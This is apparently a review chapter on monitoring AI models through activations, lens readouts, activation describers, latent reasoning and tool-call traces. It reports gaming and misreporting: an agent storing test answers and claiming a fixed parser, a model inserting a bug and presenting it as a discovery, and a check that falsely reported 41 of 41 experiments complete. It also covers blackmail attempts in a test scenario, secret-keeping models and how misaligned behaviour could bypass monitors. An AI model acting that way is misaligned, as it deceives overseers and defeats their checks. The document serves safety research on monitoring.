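lens(**h**) = softmax(**W**_U norm(**J**_ℓ **h**)).

If **J** left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The averaging captures what an activation generally inclines the model to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one sentence. It also gives each vocabulary token its own direction at each layer.

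The J-space is the set of activations that can be written as a weighted sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. A program lists the contents of an activation by searching for the combination that best approximates it. In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, this combination never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they showed only the next token. In the layers between, they often included intermediate results. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49.

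### What happens when the J-space changes

A readout could name a concept that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the readout, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else as it was, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

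Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged activations over several prompts that implied it to get a vector for the concept without using the lens. They then split this vector into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each separately on 90 prompts.

| What the experimenters swapped | New answer as expected |
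|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part made up only about 10–15% of the vector's variance, so this is good evidence that these directions have an unusual role in the model's inferences. The lens selects directions by their effect on output, so some influence on the model's words is unsurprising, but this selection doesn't guarantee that the directions carry intermediate steps.

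Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace of neuroscience, a limited store whose contents many brain processes can read. If the comparison holds, routine processing should bypass the J-space, and some of it did. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 misidentified the language of a Spanish passage and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width while no number appeared in the readout, though numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line.

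This limits what a monitor can expect to find. The researchers acknowledge that training could make a misaligned behaviour automatic, so that it no longer passes through the J-space. The lens also outputs only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by deriving a direction from the text of each candidate phrase.

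A list of words also doesn't show how they relate to each other. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results and ignored them as an attempted manipulation. It also appeared when Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. An alert on that word would flag both cases, but only the second is misconduct.

The lens was more informative when combined with an intervention. In the blackmail scenario with the email assistant, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens output while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test therefore seems to have prevented some of the blackmail, though the model still refused on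 ethical grounds in most of the altered runs.

### Models that answer questions about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) broadened the training so that one such model could answer many kinds of question.

An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the monitored model. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the Oracle's second layer, a program adds each activation **v** to the Oracle's own activation **h** at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

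**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ **v** / ‖**v**‖.

The Oracle then writes its answer as ordinary text. Training used about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training task | What the Oracle has to answer | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt questions | Which persona or constraint the model is following | The model's instructions |
| Classification | Yes-or-no questions about a text | Labels from seven existing datasets |
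| Context prediction | Up to 20 tokens before or after the activations | The text itself |

The main tests used models fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one, the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never says it. The Oracle, which had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The gap was smaller on a task where models followed hidden instructions, with 59% for the Oracle and 52% for the best earlier method.

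Text-based methods, such as having the model complete a message that begins with "The secret is", were still competitive. The Oracle matched or beat the best of them on only two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say that current Oracles tend to give false details and answers too vague to be wrong. They thought the training questions might encourage this, since the activations often don't contain the answers. So they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly present in that part's activations.

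This and several smaller changes raised the Oracle's score on their benchmark, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. But they call the gain in capability marginal and say the new Oracles still often invent details. They also found that a reader can often learn the same thing from the chain of thought.

### Passing an activation through a written description

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, but for most activations nobody knows what the right description would be. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem with two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the copy resemble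 the original, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes the objective as

maximise cos(AR(AV(**h**)), **h**),

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The training needs no labels, so it can use any text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions also became more informative as training went on, although the objective doesn't require this.

An operator who fine-tunes a model would prefer not to train a new verbaliser each time. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to 12 Taboo models fine-tuned from the models the verbalisers were trained on. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. This is promising for a reviewer who can read many positions, but the description of any one position would usually omit the word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences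 with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and verbalised the difference, which recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

### Descriptions that the describer invents

A language model will write something fluent about almost any vector. A describer given an activation from the coding agent and asked about the agent's plan might answer that the agent intends to store the test's answers, only because agents often do that when a test is weak. It could also recover the surrounding text from the activation and reason from that, which researchers call text inversion. Such an answer may be correct, but it adds nothing for a reviewer who already has the text log.

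Researchers can test for text inversion by comparing the describer with a language model that receives only the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on tasks where the describer extracts features of the input. The text-only model did at least as well as the describers. Li and colleagues also had a separate model reconstruct the input from an activation, then had a language model answer from the reconstructed text. If this method works as well as the describer, the describer's success is no evidence that it reports anything beyond the input.

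A tie in such a comparison may only mean that the questions were too easy to answer from the text, so it doesn't prove that the describer ignores the rest of the activation. Bauer and colleagues asked the harder question of why a model was about to backtrack. The original Oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than the monitored model's score when it answered from the full text. The Oracle therefore seems to have used something the text didn't make obvious, though 2.10 is still a poor score.

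Secret-word tests are useful for the same reason, since the word never appears in the text. They still need a text-only comparison if the monitored model has given hints, because a good reader could use the hints to guess a secret word like "moon".

Training a natural language autoencoder partly tests its descriptions, because a description that ignored the activation would lead to a poor copy. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that an accurate copy shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. A false sentence can also contain that information. For example, if the verbaliser wrote "the agent is baking bread" whenever the coding agent planned to store answers, and the reconstructor learned the association, the copy would be excellent even though the description was useless to a reader.

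*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result by Chalnev. Descriptions from his decoder identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Identifying one item among 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which a paragraph's incidental details can easily provide.

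A copy of an activation can also score high on similarity while omitting something important. If the J-space accounts for 10% of the activation's squared length, a copy that leaves it out but gets everything else right has a cosine similarity of about √0.90, or 0.95. That 10% could include the intermediate conclusion most important for monitoring. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore judges each claim in a description separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

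Interventions can also check whether a description depends on the activation and whether the agent uses the information described. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* swaps the activation while keeping the candidate phrases fixed, to see whether their ranking changes. For the coding agent, an experimenter could replace the activation given to the describer with one from a run in which the agent planned a general parser. If the description still mentions stored answers, it probably came from the describer's expectations. A description that does change may still concern information the agent never uses, as with a probe. Testing that requires changing the activation inside the agent itself, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant".

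An easier precaution is to ask the same question several times and keep only consistent answers. On the secret-word task, an Oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least eight out of ten samples agreed on, 94.3% were right. However, only 19.4% of cases had such an answer, so the filter gave a correct answer in about 18% of all cases.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make the describer's work easier to inspect. Their system first reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only that text, so a reviewer can read it and see what an answer is based on. The system recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general content than the best alternative and up to 9.3 points more of the details. However, it is designed to reconstruct the source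 text, so it would add little where a log already contains that text.

### Models that leave no text to log

In latent reasoning, a model works through intermediate steps as vectors. It feeds its last-layer activation back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, and repeats this several times before writing the answer. The text log contains only the question and the answer, so even a describer that only recovered the content of each step could be valuable.

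The vectors may not correspond to separate steps, though. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that existing training methods can produce vectors that alternate between two groups, or end in several that are nearly identical. A vocabulary readout of six alternating vectors would contain roughly the same two lists of words, three times each. Their method, PMPS, counters this during training by comparing the vectors with the activations of a written chain of thought, matching both to a shared set of learned reference vectors called prototypes. With a small Llama model, PMPS averaged 57.7% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for the best alternative. A lens can produce more varied words from more distinct vectors, but the prototypes are unlabeled, so the training doesn't ensure that those words describe the reasoning.

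Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, measured how much monitoring suffers when the written reasoning disappears. They trained or obtained four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

- One answers directly.
- One writes out its reasoning.
- CODI reasons in vectors that it learns mainly from the final answer and from a version of itself that reasons in text.
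- SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to turn each vector into the corresponding written step.

The monitor had to detect whether a hint, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is 1020, had changed the model's answer. The researchers checked whether it had by running each question with and without the hint. The hint was always correct. With a wrong hint, the monitor could have detected reliance from the wrong answer alone. The two latent models originally did worse on mathematics with a hint than without one, so the researchers trained all four versions further to use hints.

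Monitors could use three kinds of trace. The native trace is the text the model writes, which for the latent models is only the answer. The verbalised trace is text produced from the latent vectors by the logit lens or by SIM-CoT's decoder. The third is the activations at the answer. A language model fine-tuned for the task read both kinds of text, and a probe read the activations. The table shows AUC on school mathematics (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (ECQA), calculated from the paper's scores on new datasets and the reported changes.

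| Model | Trace | GSM8K | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Native | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| | Activations | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Written reasoning | Native | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| | Activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| CODI | Native | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | Verbalised, logit lens | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| | Activations | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | Native | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| | Verbalised, logit lens | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| | Verbalised, decoder | 0.83 | 0.80 |
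| | Activations | 0.90 | 0.78 |

On mathematics, the logit lens recovered most of what the missing text would have provided. Its readouts were noisy but often contained numbers from the calculation. SIM-CoT's decoder, which was trained to write out the steps, helped less. On the common-sense questions, the decoder began every step with "People", and neither method did much better than the answer alone.

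Written reasoning helped on mathematics because hints left visible contradictions. When the model relied on a hint, its answer disagreed with its last calculation in 79% of cases, compared with 4% when it did not. On common-sense questions, the model could find plausible support for almost any option, so a similar mismatch appeared in only 26% of cases. When the researchers forced a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in those cases with reasoning from other questions, the AUC of the monitor reading the text rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

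Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written. The results support this for their setup, but a monitor scored 0.87 on mathematics by reading direct answers with no reasoning, which suggests some caution. The hints were always correct, so a model that relied on one would have answered wrongly without it. Any of the monitors, including the probes, could therefore partly predict reliance by recognising difficult problems.

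The common-sense results are a weak test of latent reasoning, since earlier studies found that removing the vectors didn't lower accuracy on such questions. On a new set of common-sense questions, the probe's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, for SIM-CoT. All four models also had only about a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a large model that does more of its reasoning in vectors.

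## Monitoring agents that use tools

An agent's tool calls leave a record even when its reasoning is hidden, so a monitor can compare what the agent wrote with what happened. For example, the monitor can inspect a file that a coding agent edited, or check the log to see whether the agent ran a test it said it ran.

Agent traces are also harder to read because they can run to hundreds of turns and much of the text comes from tools. An agent that gets 2,000 tokens back on each of 300 turns collects 600,000 tokens of tool results. The meaning of a step often depends on one of those results. "Delete the old copy" is harmless if the last directory listing showed a temporary file, but serious if it showed the user's only backup.

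A result can also go out of date. Suppose the coding agent reads the test file at turn 5, and a colleague adds more dates to it at turn 100. The statement that the test calls the parser on only three dates was true at turn 5 but is false when the agent acts on it at turn 200. A monitor needs to track which results a step relies on, as in a dependency graph, and when the agent obtained them.

### What standard tracing records

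Engineers commonly record the work of a complex program as spans. A span describes one operation, with its start and end times and a set of named values called attributes. Spans can contain other spans, so an agent's run forms a tree of model calls and tool calls. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises such records. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span represents one call to a model, and its name combines the operation with the model, as in "chat gpt-4". The attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* include the following:

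| What an operator might ask | Where the answer would be | Form |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of operation was it? | Operation name, such as "chat" or "execute_tool" | Mostly a fixed list |
| Which tool did the agent call, and how? | Tool name, call identifier and arguments | Structured, but a shell command is still a string |
| What came back? | Tool call result | Structured or text, depending on the tool |
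| How much did the model reason? | Number of reasoning tokens | Number |
| What did it write? | Output messages | Free text inside a structured message |
| Did an evaluator approve? | Score, label and explanation | Number, short label and free text |
| Why did the agent run this command? | No attribute | – |

Two runs of the coding agent could have identical trees even if one stored three answers and the other wrote a general parser. Both trees would show a file read, an edit and a test run, in the same order and with the same tool names. Only the messages and the edited code would differ, so a monitor still has to interpret them.

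The message text may also be missing. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, and programs may let users filter or truncate them. Its conventions for model calls are still marked as in development, so attribute names may change.

### Reconstructing reasoning the agent did not show

Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, proposed the term "cognitive observability" for monitoring how an agent makes decisions, in addition to its speed, cost and errors. The term covers user feedback and checks on the agent's output, but the researchers concentrated on recovering reasoning from models that answer without writing any. Asking such a model to explain itself during the task changes its prompt, and can change its answer. Their system, Watson, instead reconstructs the reasoning afterwards:

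1. A second agent, the surrogate, runs on the same model as the original agent, with the same sampling settings.
2. The surrogate receives the original prompt and answer, and writes reasoning that could connect them. This needs a model trained to fill in missing text. With other models, the surrogate reasons from the prompt alone, and Watson discards attempts that reach a different answer.
3. Watson hides each part of the prompt in turn and measures how much the model's token probabilities change. A large change means that the part was influential.
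4. A language-model judge rejects reasoning that neglects the influential parts or dwells on the others. In the experiments, the process continued until at least ten attempts had passed.
5. Another model summarises what those attempts have in common.

The researchers first tried this by hand on two bugs in Django, a web framework. A coding agent called AutoCodeRover had looked for both in the wrong files. In one case, the reconstruction focused on a test file. After a developer added a hint that the fix was not in any test file, the agent found the right place. But the agent's wrong answer had already pointed to the test file, so the developer might have written the same hint without the reconstruction.

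A larger experiment controlled for this. A language model wrote a hint based on either the agent's answer alone or both the answer and the reconstruction, and the agent tried again. The table shows how often the second attempt was right. The rows for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, are averages over three runs.

| Task | Hint from the answer alone | Hint from the answer and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
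| Locating bugs, AutoCodeRover | 71 of 103 | 75 of 103 |
| Locating bugs, OpenHands | 33 of 57 | 34 of 57 |
| MMLU, filling in the middle | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| MMLU, discarding other answers | 64.3% | 65.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Even a clear gain would show only that the reconstructions were useful, because a second analysis of a problem can produce a good hint whether or not the agent originally reasoned that way.

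Rombaut and colleagues also compared reconstructions with reasoning that a model had written. They ran Qwen3-8B on 374 questions, first with its reasoning mode on and then with it off, and used Watson to reconstruct the reasoning behind the answers from the second run. The two runs gave the same answer to 307 questions. For 212 of these (69.1%), a language-model judge rated the reconstruction equivalent to the written reasoning.

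The researchers suggest that some of the other 95 reconstructions might be closer to the truth, since written reasoning isn't always faithful. That is possible, but the experiment provides no evidence for it. The written reasoning also came from a different run, so even a perfect reconstruction of the direct answer might not have matched it.

The more basic difficulty is that many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. The coding agent could have stored three answers because it thought the request was for a placeholder, because it found a general parser too hard, or because it was only trying to pass the test. All three explanations depend on the same parts of the prompt, so Watson's check would probably accept them all. The summary then keeps what is most common among the surrogate's attempts, so it could drop an unusual motive that a monitor most needs to detect.

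### Making the agent state its reasons

A simpler way to get a reason is to require one with every command. In one design for coding agents, the shell tool runs a command only if the agent also gives a short written reason and labels the command as one of seven types: collecting information, changing state, testing a hypothesis, verifying finished work, setting up, reverting a change, or cleaning up temporary files.

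An action's type depends on the agent's purpose, which the command alone often doesn't reveal. Running a project's tests is a hypothesis test if the agent expects a particular failure, but verification if it is confirming finished work. The agent's written reason for an action can also expose a mistake early. In one run, an agent stated that a summary should count four customers, although the instructions implied seven. A supervisor reading that reason could have caught the error before the final check failed.

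A program can also check some declarations. If the agent says it is only collecting information but its command deletes a file, the tool can refuse to run the command. Matching patterns in the command is crude because it can miss a deletion inside a script and block a harmless search for the word "rm". Comparing the files before and after the command runs would be more reliable, but the damage may already be done unless the command runs in an isolated copy.

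The reason is harder to check because it is the agent's own claim. The coding agent could declare its edit as a change of state and give the reason "to make the parser return the correct values for the dates in the test". The type would be right and the reason true, but the reason leaves out that the parser will fail on every other date.

Unlike Watson's reconstructions, these reasons come from the agent itself and exist before the command runs. But requiring them changes the agent's instructions, which could change its behaviour, and adds tokens to every call. The published demonstrations of this design cover two small tasks, with eight and 15 tool calls, so they provide little evidence of how often the declarations would be wrong in practice.

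### Labelling failures in groups of agents

When several agents work together, they use each other's messages as evidence, and a mistake can surface long after it was made. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduces MAST, a set of labels for such failures. Experts read more than 150 traces and identified 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Examples of failure modes |
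|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, verifying incorrectly |

The human annotators reached a very high kappa of 0.88. They refined the definitions by comparing their labels over several rounds, so people new to the scheme might agree less. Cemri et al. also built an automatic labeller from a language model. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which uses MAST to analyse its own agents, reports 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 for the labeller's agreement with the experts. These figures imply an expected chance agreement of about 74%, probably because most failure modes are absent from most traces.

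A MAST label doesn't by itself show why a run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also applied the labels to successful runs, and found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Some repetition is a normal part of exploring a problem. *Ask Your Advisor* labels only failed runs, so it can't show whether a label is just as common in successful ones.

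Which labels apply also depends on how the system works. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of MAST's modes, including repeated steps and lost history, occur only when agents share a process, not when each agent keeps its own private context. Systems with private contexts also fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover, such as when no agent discovers that another has a needed capability.

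Finding rare failures requires many traces. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed traces into six broad categories with 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 traces covered all six categories but only 80.8% of the labels, and it took 2,000 traces to cover 99.2%. Misreading a tool's output was among the rarest failures, so an operator who reads a few dozen traces could easily conclude that it never happens.

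Language models can also disagree about the cause of a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test and observability suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error message. Additional judge models, given the final response and the correct answer, disagreed about why some of the runs had failed. They had no trace to read, which probably made the task harder.

### Measuring ignored evidence

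An agent may run a useful test and then ignore the result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as simulating materials and identifying unknown ions in a solution, across eight scientific domains. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of a sample of 626 annotated traces.

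To measure ignored evidence, they turned each trace into a graph:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the trace in windows of 20 messages, each overlapping the next by five. It labelled hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, commitments and final answers. Every tool result counted as evidence.
2. In a second pass, the model added links between these items, such as evidence that informs a judgement or contradicts a hypothesis. It had to support each link with a quotation.
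3. A program searched the graph for set patterns. In the pattern for ignored evidence, the agent collects a piece of evidence but nothing later uses it.

The 68% is the share of traces that contain this pattern, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent fails to use 5% of its tool results, a run with 30 results has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% chance of containing at least one unused result. Many unused results may be unimportant, since even a message confirming that a file was saved counts as evidence.

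The detailed results fit this explanation. The rate was 82% on tasks with a fairly fixed procedure, but 60% on tasks where the agent had to test hypotheses and evidence mattered most. It was also 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, although the Claude model performed best overall. Claude also tended to make more tool calls, which gave it more results to leave unused. (The introduction to the paper's appendix gives 88% for Claude, which conflicts with the 81% in the detailed table.)

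Missing links could raise the rate further. If an agent uses a result 20 messages later, the two messages never appear in the same window, so the annotator may not connect them. The human review probably wouldn't have caught these omissions. Three experts reviewed annotations from 25 traces and agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but they seem to have judged only the items and links that the model had proposed.

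The experts' kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly every annotation as correct. Two reviewers who each accept 96% of annotations at random would agree about 92% of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that adjusts for this imbalance, which gives 0.853. The adjusted value shows that the experts rarely disagreed, but not that they could agree on which annotations were wrong.

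Changing the evidence is a more direct test. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) compared answers from agents, including recent Claude models, before and after experimenters removed or reversed the data behind the correct answer. When the data were removed, agents stated in 35% of runs that the remaining data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. When the data were reversed, the agents' answers matched the reversed data in only 61% of runs.

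In most of the runs where the agent kept the original answer after a reversal, it never mentioned a conflict. Keeping that answer can be reasonable, since the agent may already know it from training, and a scientist might also distrust data that contradict established results. A monitor can most easily flag the runs where the agent called the data insufficient and answered anyway, because the contradiction is in the record.

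### Comparing the request, plan, action and report

A structured record could keep each of the coding agent's claims separate from the evidence for it, such as a test the agent ran after its edit.

| Item | Kind | Content | Source | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Request | Repair the date parser | User | – |
| E1 | Evidence | The test uses three dates | Test file | – |
| P1 | Intention | Return the expected value for each date | Agent | R1, E1 |
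| A1 | Action | Three inputs now give three stored answers | Edited file | P1 |
| E2 | Evidence | The test passes | Test output | A1 |
| C1 | Report | "The test passes" | Agent | E2 |
| C2 | Report | "The date parser is fixed" | Agent | R1, A1, E2 |

The monitor treats the items from the agent as claims and checks them against the other items. E1 supports the premise of the plan, and E2 supports the report that the test passes. The agent also did exactly what it planned, so a monitor that only compared stated intentions with actions would clear this run.

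The flag should come from C2. The agent reports that the parser is fixed, but its edit covers only three dates, when the request was for dates in general. A program can confirm this by calling the parser on a fourth date. If the call fails, the report is false, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The monitor could also have raised a warning before the edit, because P1 doesn't do what R1 asks. That warning would have come early enough to stop the agent, but it relies on interpreting the request. If the user had asked for a placeholder that returns fixed values, the same plan would have been fine.

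Other versions of the run would fail in different places.

| What the agent does | Plan fits request | Edit fits plan | Report fits edit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to store three answers, does so, reports a repair | No | Yes | No | Flag |
| Plans a general parser, stores three answers, reports a repair | Yes | No | No | Flag |
| Plans to store three answers, does so, says so | No | Yes | Yes | Ask the user |
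| Plans a general parser, writes it, reports a repair | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The record is reliable only if its links and sources are accurate. A language model would probably have to identify some of the links, and the models that read the text for ReasoningFlow often got links wrong. The actions and results should come directly from the files and tools, because an agent's summary can repeat the agent's mistakes.

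A monitor also has to check the final report against the original request. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check whether its experiments were complete. It based the program on a schedule that left out four of the planned experiments, and the program reported 41 out of 41 complete.

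## Whether written reasoning means what it says

A monitor can check an agent's report against the files the agent edited, but no file records why the agent chose its plan. To learn why, the monitor usually has to rely on the agent's written reasoning. Its words may not mean what a reader takes them to mean. It may leave out what determined the answer, even when the model could not have answered without reasoning. It may also be too condensed for a weaker model or a person to follow.

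### Traces that describe another problem

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which the model generates and then uses as input, from reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading those tokens as English. It argues that researchers should interpret the tokens by their role as working memory, not by their English meaning. The role and the meaning can match, for example when a model writes down a subtotal and later adds to it. But a token could also carry information that its English meaning doesn't include.

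In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trace has to be about the problem to be useful. They trained small transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training data were 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a trace of the A\* search that found it.

A\* keeps a list of squares that it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly explores the square with the lowest value of

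f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. In the trace, a "create" line records each square that joins the list and a "close" line records each square explored. Every line therefore has an exact meaning, and a program can replay the search to check it. The program rejects a trace that enters a wall, explores a square that isn't on the list, never reaches the goal, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

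In the main experiment, the researchers kept each maze and its correct path but swapped in the trace from another maze. The table shows how often the models then found a correct path through new mazes. The first three maze types have no loops, and the last two are more like caves. The Qwen3-8B results come from a later experiment with a pretrained model.

| Model and training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
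|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Wilson | None | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| | Correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Small, Searchformer | Correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| | Swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | None | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| | Correct | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
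| | Swapped | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Small models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct traces on Wilson mazes, and better on Searchformer mazes, but they never wrote a valid trace. Their traces described a search through a different maze, usually starting from the wrong square. A trace can therefore improve a model's answers without containing anything true about the problem.

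Valmeekam and colleagues think a consistent pattern matters more than correct content. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They speculate that the tokens work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. The extra tokens might also help by giving the model more computation, but the experiments don't test this. The model could work on the real maze in its activations while writing about a different one, and a probe might then find information that the text lacks.

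Methods that look at one step at a time would not flag such a model, because each line is a well-formed search step. It would be easy to label, and its embedding would be similar to those of genuine search steps. A language-model monitor that could see the maze might detect that the trace goes through walls. But it would then have to flag every trace, including the 83% that came before a correct path on Wilson mazes.

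The researchers also report a pronounced lack of correlation between valid traces and correct answers, but their figures for models trained on correct traces suggest otherwise. Averaged over the five maze types, the figures imply that the small Searchformer model found a correct path after about 97% of its valid traces and 10% of its invalid ones. The 97% figure is partly a matter of definition, because the program rejects any trace that doesn't match the final path. If those mismatched traces counted as valid and all their paths were wrong, the figure would still be about 83%. For this model, checking the trace would be a good way to find wrong answers.

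The connection was weaker on unfamiliar problems. When a model trained on shorter searches got mazes that needed longer ones, only 52% to 62% of its correct paths came after a valid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also weakened the connection. On Searchformer mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

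### How far the maze result extends

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw the much broader conclusion that treating these tokens as a model's thoughts has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and leads researchers in unproductive directions. They accept that people can often interpret passages in the traces as reasoning. But they argue that a model trained on human writing would produce such passages whether or not they matched its computation, so any match may be accidental. They recommend checking the solution itself instead of judging it by the trace. Their position doesn't cover tool calls, which must have a meaning outside the model, or research into how the tokens help the model.

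Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of an "aha" that DeepSeek's researchers noticed in a trace and presented as a moment of insight. When people say "aha", something has usually just changed in their minds. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model has no such internal state, and that its next computation differs only because the text is one token longer. This is a good reason not to take the word as proof of an insight, but it doesn't rule one out, because the activations that produced "aha" could already have reflected a contradiction or a new approach in the preceding text.

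They also cite studies of pretrained models. In one, the group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on questions that could be broken into checkable parts. Models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than models trained on correct traces. In another, by Dacheng Li and co-authors, a model still improved a great deal after training on traces with largely incorrect mathematics. These studies show that a model can benefit from learning the form of a trace even when the content is wrong, but they don't establish that the traces of ordinary reasoning models are unrelated to the problems.

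The maze experiment with Qwen3-8B tests more directly whether the result extends to pretrained models. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search written out in structured English. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but the table doesn't support this well. On four of the five maze types, Qwen did worse with swapped traces than with no traces. Correct traces raised its accuracy on DFS mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%, and on the three types without loops, every correct answer followed a valid trace.

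Models trained on swapped traces did much better than the original Qwen model, which solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But so did models trained on solutions alone, so the improvement can't be attributed to the swapped traces. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen may have already learned to solve mazes and only needed to learn the answer format. The benefit of any trace is also hard to measure when accuracy without one is already 99.7%.

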